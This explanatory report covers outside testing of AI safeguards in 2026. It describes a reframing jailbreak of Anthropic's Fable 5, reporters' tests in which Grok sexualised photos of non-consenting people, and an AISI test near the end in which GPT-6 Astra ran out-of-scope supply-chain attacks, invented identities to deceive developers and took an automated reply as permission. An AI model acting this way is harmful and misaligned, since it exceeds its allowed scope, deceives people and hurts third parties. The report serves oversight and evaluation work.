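Developers can withdraw that goodwill quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting AISI test it, although it had given similar American organisations access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, says this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic hadn't explained why. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

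Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises press reports that the White House was reversing this decision by 11 October. AISI has since tested at least one new American model before release, the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that broke into Zero Energy.

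A missed pre-release test is hard to make up for. AISI can still open an ordinary account and attack Fable 5.1, but without the classifier scores, the unprotected version or the internal documents, it would learn little more than any other customer could. Its results would also come too late to influence the launch, which Ticong identifies as the main loss. The British government planned in October to give AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but companies can still refuse it access. American testers may get more access to Anthropic's models, since Anthropic promised to work more closely with the US government on pre-release testing when it brought Fable 5 back in July.

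The public sees little of what the institutes learn. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't identify the system whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes, and AISI says it did not set out to compare particular models or developers. AISI has a good reason to keep its methods secret, because they would help attackers. That is a weaker reason to withhold companies' names, although naming the weakest product could send attackers to it. An institute that relies on companies for access is presumably also reluctant to embarrass them. A hospital choosing between two models can therefore learn from AISI that protection varies a lot between companies, but not which of the two is better protected.

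Test results also go out of date. As early as October 2024, AISI listed newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that matter for testing, and the safeguards change just as fast. AISI's test of Fable 5 was out of date within a month of the launch, when Anthropic added the extra classifier. Anthropic has since released two newer versions.

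## The June 2026 dispute over a reported bypass of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw it. Amazon researchers had got the model to do security work that it refused when they asked directly. People then argued mostly about how much the bypass mattered, and few of them seem to have read Amazon's report.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

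Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in launch week, found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought up the bypass on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

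Accounts of the next day differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for not taking the problem seriously, while a source close to Anthropic said it never refused to fix anything.

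Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable or Mythos models. US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

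Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

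In his letter lifting the controls, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

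### What the report described, and who had read it

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her account. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but wrote patches when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the patches to learn where the flaws were. The researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that tested the patches.

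Anthropic also says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the bypass sound more serious.

The people who judged the bypass had very different evidence in front of them:

| Who | What they had to go on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | Amazon's report and calls from at least five other companies | The bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities |
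| Anthropic | A report that it believed was the basis of the order, and its own tests | The bypass was minor and gave attackers nothing new |
| Katie Moussouris | A copy of the report from Anthropic | The model was doing normal defensive work |
| Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief | Conversations with technical staff involved in the dispute | The findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models |
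| Most signatories of Stamos's open letter | Apparently second-hand accounts | The government should lift the controls |

Anthropic was unsure at first what the government had seen. On 12 June it said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it understood they had received one potential jailbreak. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround. The other five may have sent the government separate findings, which don't seem to have become public, so Amazon's report may not be all of the evidence.

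Moussouris is the only named outsider known to have read the report and described it in detail. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her, although she has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", but that view has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly.

### How serious the bypass was

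The government's supporters made two different claims. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat, while Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. Nothing in the public descriptions of Amazon's report supports the second claim, which would mean that Fable 5's cyber safeguards had failed almost completely.

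An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is a reasonable reason to single out Anthropic's model, but it justifies action over the bypass only if the bypass gave users abilities close to Mythos's.

Anthropic tested other models on the same work as Fable 5. It says Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. In its June statement, Anthropic said other models could find the flaws without any bypass.

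Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, and its account omits success rates and the number of attempts each model needed. But anyone with Amazon's report could easily check the comparison by repeating it with publicly available models.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Stamos reached a similar view from talking with the technical staff. On Sunday 14 June he and other security leaders sent an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". About 100 people had signed by Monday and nearly 150 by Tuesday, including security staff from Nvidia, Google and Adobe.

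The letter argued that the bypass allowed only secure code review, which defenders need and other models already offer. This argument agrees with Moussouris's account and Anthropic's tests. It is much stronger than the letter's broader claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

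Moussouris objected to calling it a bypass, because the model is meant to help people repair code. But Fable 5 refused a request under one description and did much of the same work under another, which is a gap in the safeguard even if the work was harmless.

The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for acting. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners were using with the cyber safeguards already removed, so they had nothing to bypass. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 even launched. The government had approved a list of 111 more organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. (SK Telecom, which some press accounts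 named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China.)

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, also played down Amazon's role. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of distributing the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other agencies had not done a review and that none was required.

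Lutnick's letter came barely a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. Officials had little time to test the reported bypass, though they could have drawn on earlier work on the model's abilities.

### The repair, and CAISI's missing verdict

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the occasional answer that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

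The second part of that claim matters because an attacker who kept retrying would probably get an answer eventually, even at a 1% failure rate. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of getting the same help.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure, if accurate, contradicts the first prediction. There is more support for the second, since the new classifier blocked more harmless requests.

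According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement on Fable 5. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report from the day Fable 5 launched, which said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

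Anthropic's sentence is hard to interpret without CAISI's own account. It doesn't give the testing time or success rate, or describe the attackers the safeguards are supposed to stop. Anthropic also says in it that CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed. CAISI may have considered the bypass minor, which would support Anthropic's view of the whole dispute. But Kessler had pointed to CAISI when a congresswoman asked who had assessed the risk behind the controls. The two positions could be compatible, since strong safeguards may still leave a risk that officials think is too high, but outsiders can't tell whether CAISI believed this.

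The government's public statements don't settle it either. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick's post on the model's return, which said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The post confirms that the government was satisfied but doesn't show what it had tested.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the talks, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a shared way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous. Anthropic announced a proposed scale on 30 June and published a draft soon afterwards. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* likens the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate ordinary software flaws.

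The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak scores zero on the first measure, capability gain, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0.

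*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless database attack example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

The right-hand column below is an informal estimate for the Amazon bypass, based on the public descriptions:

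| Measure | What raises the score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Limited: it exposed several flaws, but mainly helped with one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little effort or skill with AI to turn it into a working attack | Moderate: the request was simple, but the researchers did further work by hand |
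| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find the technique, or it is already public | High: it used ordinary language, and the press soon described it |

Anthropic's evidence puts the bypass at CJS-0, however easy it was to find and use. If officials were right that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities, it would score high on capability gain and probably rate near the top of the scale. The two sides' disagreement is almost entirely about capability gain, the first row.

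Anthropic's comparison settles the question only for the flaws in Amazon's report. These were already known and, according to Anthropic, relatively simple, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them too. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 found none of 20 such flaws when testers used the bypass, the safeguards would still be blocking the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. If it found 15, the bypass would be serious, and Amazon's examples would have been too easy to show it. Anthropic or CAISI may have run such a test, but neither has published one.

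Capability gain also changes over time. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been a major gain for attackers. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw. A bypass can therefore become less severe without any repair, because other companies have released better models.

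That makes sense as a measure of what one jailbreak adds. But if several companies' models share a weakness, each company can point to the others and score the jailbreak of its own model as zero, even though attackers would be worse off if all the companies fixed it.

In late November 2026, nearly five months after publishing the scale, Anthropic still described it as an early draft, and the industry does not seem to have agreed on a version. A government that receives another report like Amazon's will still have to decide for itself how much the bypass matters, and the company whose model is in question will probably still run the comparison.

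## Grok's image restrictions, tested by reporters

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in public, whereas few outsiders ever saw the evidence against Fable 5. In the last days of 2025, Grok began posting altered photos that showed real people in bikinis or sexual poses, and anyone on the social network X could see them. When X announced restrictions in January 2026, reporters could test them with ordinary accounts.

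### How many images Grok made

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owns. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask the account to alter it, and the account would post the result underneath. Grok also works as a chatbot inside X and as a separate app and website. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025. According to internal documents it also cites, the safety team had two or three people for most of that year.

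Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that requests to undress people grew through December and surged on the 31st, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

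The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated how many of these were sexualised. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European research group AI Forensics, had already given a count.

| Who counted | Images examined | How they sorted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 posted from 25 December to 1 January, collected without filtering by content | A Google AI model, with 100 images checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
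| New York Times | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January | One AI model to find women and another to find sexual content, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 posted from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |

The percentages differ partly because the analyses used different definitions. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the New York Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure. None of the three analyses could measure consent, and some people presumably asked for pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok came from someone other than the original poster. That figure covers every kind of request, so it's only a rough guide to the image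 requests.

CCDH's estimate for children is less certain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table behind it. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

Chance variation in a sample of that size gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes in judging age from a picture. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the evidence doesn't support that wording. The 23,000 is a central estimate, and CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so the number of images that meet a legal definition may be lower.

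### What X said it had restricted

Musk at first put the responsibility on users, warning on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 8 January X limited image creation through the account to paying subscribers. (AI Forensics dates this to the 9th.)

The main announcement came late on 14 January. DW and TechSpot (2026) quote the statement from X's safety team, which made several promises of different scope:

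| Product | What X promised | Which users | Which countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | No editing of photos to show real people in revealing clothing | Everyone, including subscribers | No limit stated |
| Grok's public account on X | No image creation or editing without a paid subscription | Non-subscribers | No limit stated |
| The public account and "Grok in X" | No generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar | Everyone | Only where such images are illegal |
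| Grok's separate app and website | Nothing | – | – |

People could easily misread these promises. The Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reported that Grok would stop editing photos this way in places where it was illegal, which merges the first promise with the third. X also didn't list the countries where such edits were illegal, so a user of the chatbot inside X couldn't know whether a block was supposed to apply to them.

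According to the same statement, X had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. A reader who relied on that phrase would expect far more than the specific promises covered.

### What the reporters found

Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A reporter from The Verge tested Grok with photos of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that he got intimate images for free from the app, the chatbot inside X and the website, which didn't require an account.

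Reuters ran the most systematic test and published it on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Six men and three women, all reporters in the United States and Britain, took part. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives the method and results in detail.

The reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. For each request, they made up a story that the photo showed a friend, colleague or stranger who hadn't consented to the edit. Sometimes they added that the person was shy or had survived abuse, or that they wanted to use the picture to degrade the person. They didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts.

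In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the image would be used to degrade them. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters asked X and xAI what they had changed between the rounds. Neither said, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

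Even the 24 requests that failed are weak evidence that Grok had a working safeguard. Only seven got a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases, Grok gave an error message, didn't respond, or drew a different person. Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every one, so a mainstream chatbot could block them.

Reuters reported that the Grok chatbot kept granting requests, while Grok's public account no longer produced nearly as many images. X had promised an outright block only on the account. If the reporters used the app or the website, X had promised nothing. If they used the chatbot inside X, whether X broke its promise depends on local law. In Britain, creating an intimate image of someone without consent became illegal only on 6 February, after both rounds of testing. The test therefore disproves the broad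 claim that Grok had stopped making such images, but it doesn't show that X's narrower promises were false.

The counts support the narrower promises. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of the drop therefore came before X's announcement or just as X made it. The share could also have dropped because people stopped asking for such images, especially once only subscribers could ask. Reuters' reporters, by contrast, made the requests themselves and saw the results.

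Nobody outside the company could do a similar count for the app and website, where most images stay private. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public links from Grok's website and found dozens that led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. The pages carry no creation dates, so some of them may be older than the restrictions.

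### Why ordinary accounts were enough

Reuters could test Grok's restrictions without xAI's help because X had said clearly what Grok would stop doing, the product was open to everyone, and anyone could see whether a picture showed a colleague in a bikini. The reporters could also test without harming anyone, because the people in the photos had in fact agreed. Because the reporters were trying to disprove a general claim, it didn't matter that their 98 requests were a small and unrepresentative sample.

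The biology block on Fable 5 is much harder to check. If the model answers a question about altering a virus, a reporter can't tell whether the answer is correct, since a wrong one may look just as convincing. A specialist could judge it by reading it, but confirming it in a laboratory might be dangerous or illegal. Publishing the answer as proof would make it available to everyone.

Cyber safeguards are somewhat easier to check, since a skilled tester can try an exploit on their own machine. But it may be unclear whether Anthropic meant to block the request. Asking for ransomware also breaks Anthropic's usage rules, so the company could close the account of someone who was only checking. Government testers have the experts and the permission that reporters lack.

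Reporters in Britain could not safely test Grok's most serious safeguard, the restriction on sexual images of children. Ofcom (2026), the country's media regulator, points out that possessing a sexual or intimate image of a child is illegal there even if a computer made it, so a reporter who got Grok to produce one would have committed a crime. AI Forensics and CCDH could only examine what Grok had already posted at other people's request.

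### Protecting people who test in good faith

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the best-known proposal, calls on AI companies to make two commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. The technical commitment is not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing.

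Someone who wants ransomware can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies such as universities could vet people, so the company being tested wouldn't choose its own critics. They also suggest giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vetting would help most with cyber and biology tests, where honest and malicious requests look alike. It wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution, because a company can't waive the criminal law.

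Testing whether models can produce sexual abuse images of children would require a change in the law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection groups do this testing.

Researchers who count what a platform publishes can be blocked or sued, and a promise that covers only requests to a chatbot would not help them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the platform. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over data it had collected from X for a report on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok figures.

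### What regulators did with the evidence

Governments acted quickly at first. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal case against X. California's attorney general began an inquiry on 14 January, and the European Commission opened its own formal case against X on 26 January.

Ofcom's case, like X's promises, didn't cover images made with the separate Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. On 3 February, the day Reuters published, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the separate service for creating illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation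 that day into how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok.

Ofcom then tested Grok much as the reporters had. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes research that staff did in February and March on X and on Grok within X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Unlike Reuters, Ofcom could also legally require X to provide information.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the public page for the case, doesn't report what the tests of Grok found. In its October update, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography, which Ofcom says wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok, without describing them. The article also repeats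 Reuters' finding about non-consensual images, which a reader could mistake for Ofcom's own.

Nine months into the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which comes before any ruling against X. It planned another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's case was still open on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. It turns partly on whether X should have assessed Grok at all. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms report each year on the risks their services create, and none of X's three reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to include it. AI Forensics wrote in January that the act didn't cover Grok's own app and website. (The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed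 on X in late 2025 has nothing to do with Grok. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* explains that it concerned X's blue checkmarks.)

A newer EU rule, the AI Act's ban on "nudification" systems, has applied since 2 December and doesn't depend on whether Grok belongs to a platform. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* says the ban extends to systems placed on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against making such images. A test like Reuters' could be direct evidence of a breach, and the other chatbots' refusals would help show which measures are reasonable. But Reuters asked for bikinis and humiliating poses, not nudity, so a reporter testing compliance with the ban would probably have to ask for more explicit images.

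## Vetted customers first: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Reporters could test Grok because anyone could use it. In 2026 OpenAI and Google released three models partly through lists of vetted customers, and people who weren't on the lists had much less to test. A company can restrict a model to listed customers, usually for a few weeks. It can also give those customers a version with fewer safeguards and the public a version with more, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

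### Who got each model, and when

On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, to about 20 customers. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the Trump administration had asked for the limit and approved the customers, and that OpenAI hadn't named any of them. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in stages because of possible unforeseen risks. Everyone else got access on 9 July.

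OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and restricted what people could do with the model more than who could use it. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, but a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI said wider access for defenders would follow through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its trusted access programme. By 30 November it had only partly kept that promise, because Blue members still got the ordinary safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also had approval for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red for everyone who wants the safeguards relaxed.

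Google used both kinds of list for Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it released the model only to members of its Fairwind programme, which Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes as governments and trusted partners. Two weeks later Google opened Argon to paying developers and subscribers, but free users still couldn't get it, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports that only Fairwind members can use a separate version with looser cyber limits. Google plans to admit hundreds more partners.

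| Release | What an outsider could confirm | What an outsider could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary accounts couldn't use it in June; from July, which cyber requests the public version blocks | Who the 20 or so customers were, why officials approved them, and whether they had the same safeguards as the public later got |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public version refuses advanced cyber requests | Who the alpha testers were, how OpenAI chose them, and which layers of protection it lifted for them |
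| Gemini 4 Argon | The public couldn't use it until October; since then, how the paid version responds | Which teams inside a partner have the special version, why Google approved them, and exactly which limits it relaxed |

### How OpenAI decides who qualifies

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. In August OpenAI divided access into the two Daybreak tiers. Blue is meant for most defenders, who review code, analyse malware or respond to break-ins. Red is for work closer to an attack, such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

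A person applying alone can get only Blue. They must be at least 18, live in a supported region and have a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID and "know your customer" checks like those banks use. Since 1 October individual members have also needed a physical security key, a small device for logging in. The login secret has to stay on the device, so a thief can't get into an approved account with a stolen password alone.

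An organisation applies through an administrator, who describes its security work and what it wants the model for. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Most of these criteria are sensible, but the last is so broad that two reviewers could easily reach different decisions about the same small consultancy.

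Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell access or build it into a product for customers, which is covered by a separate partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies allowed to put the models into security products and services. More people therefore benefit from a relaxed model than OpenAI has vetted, although customers of these products may never use the model directly.

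OpenAI continues monitoring after approval and can still block a request that looks offensive or ambiguous. It also applies a stricter refusal policy to any account it considers high-risk. Members lose access if they remove their security key or drop the required account protections, and must pass the identity check again to regain it. OpenAI doesn't explain failed checks, and its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

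OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An applicant can prove their identity and still lie about their plans. The rule about permission is particularly hard to enforce, because a request to break into a client's network looks much the same as a request to break into a stranger's.

### What approval changes

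Approval for a tier doesn't lift the same safeguards on every model. OpenAI listed these settings on 30 November:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
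| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a further approval |

The two Cyber models are specialised for security work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected Red customers, who must also connect from internet addresses registered with OpenAI. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI planned to extend access to every approved Red customer within weeks.

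"Fewer refusals" is vague. Axios reported in August that Blue members got GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, meaning the classifiers and other controls around the model. But OpenAI warns approved users that system-level controls may still block, slow or reroute their requests. OpenAI may have removed only some of these controls, or changed the arrangement since August, and someone outside the programme can't tell which.

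Even approved users can have trouble telling which safeguards apply to them. They have to switch on the relaxed setting for each request or session, and OpenAI warns users of GPT-6.1 Terra that an ordinary response doesn't show that the setting is on. A researcher with Daybreak approval could therefore forget to turn the setting on, publish a high refusal rate and attribute it to the wrong tier.

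The published rules also have exceptions. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red, but says some individuals "may have access as an exception". It doesn't say how many or why.

### When the vetting itself fails

In a notice to individual Blue members, OpenAI said it had fixed a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised and told members to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

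The notice doesn't include the number of accounts or whether anyone was wrongly approved. The removal of access suggests that OpenAI no longer trusted those approvals, but some or all of the members may have been legitimate. The public version of the model would have behaved normally throughout, so no test from an ordinary account could have revealed the fault.

The size of the programme makes occasional mistakes likely. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. To use invented figures, if there were 5,000 members and one in every 1,000 had been wrongly approved, five people would have relaxed safeguards by mistake. Whether that mattered would depend mostly on their tier and how quickly the monitoring caught them.

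### Why a test result has to name the version

Before Astra's release, the UK AISI tested the model in a simulation with the cyber classifiers switched off. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack software outside the scope of its task, particularly through a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

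Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated that as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

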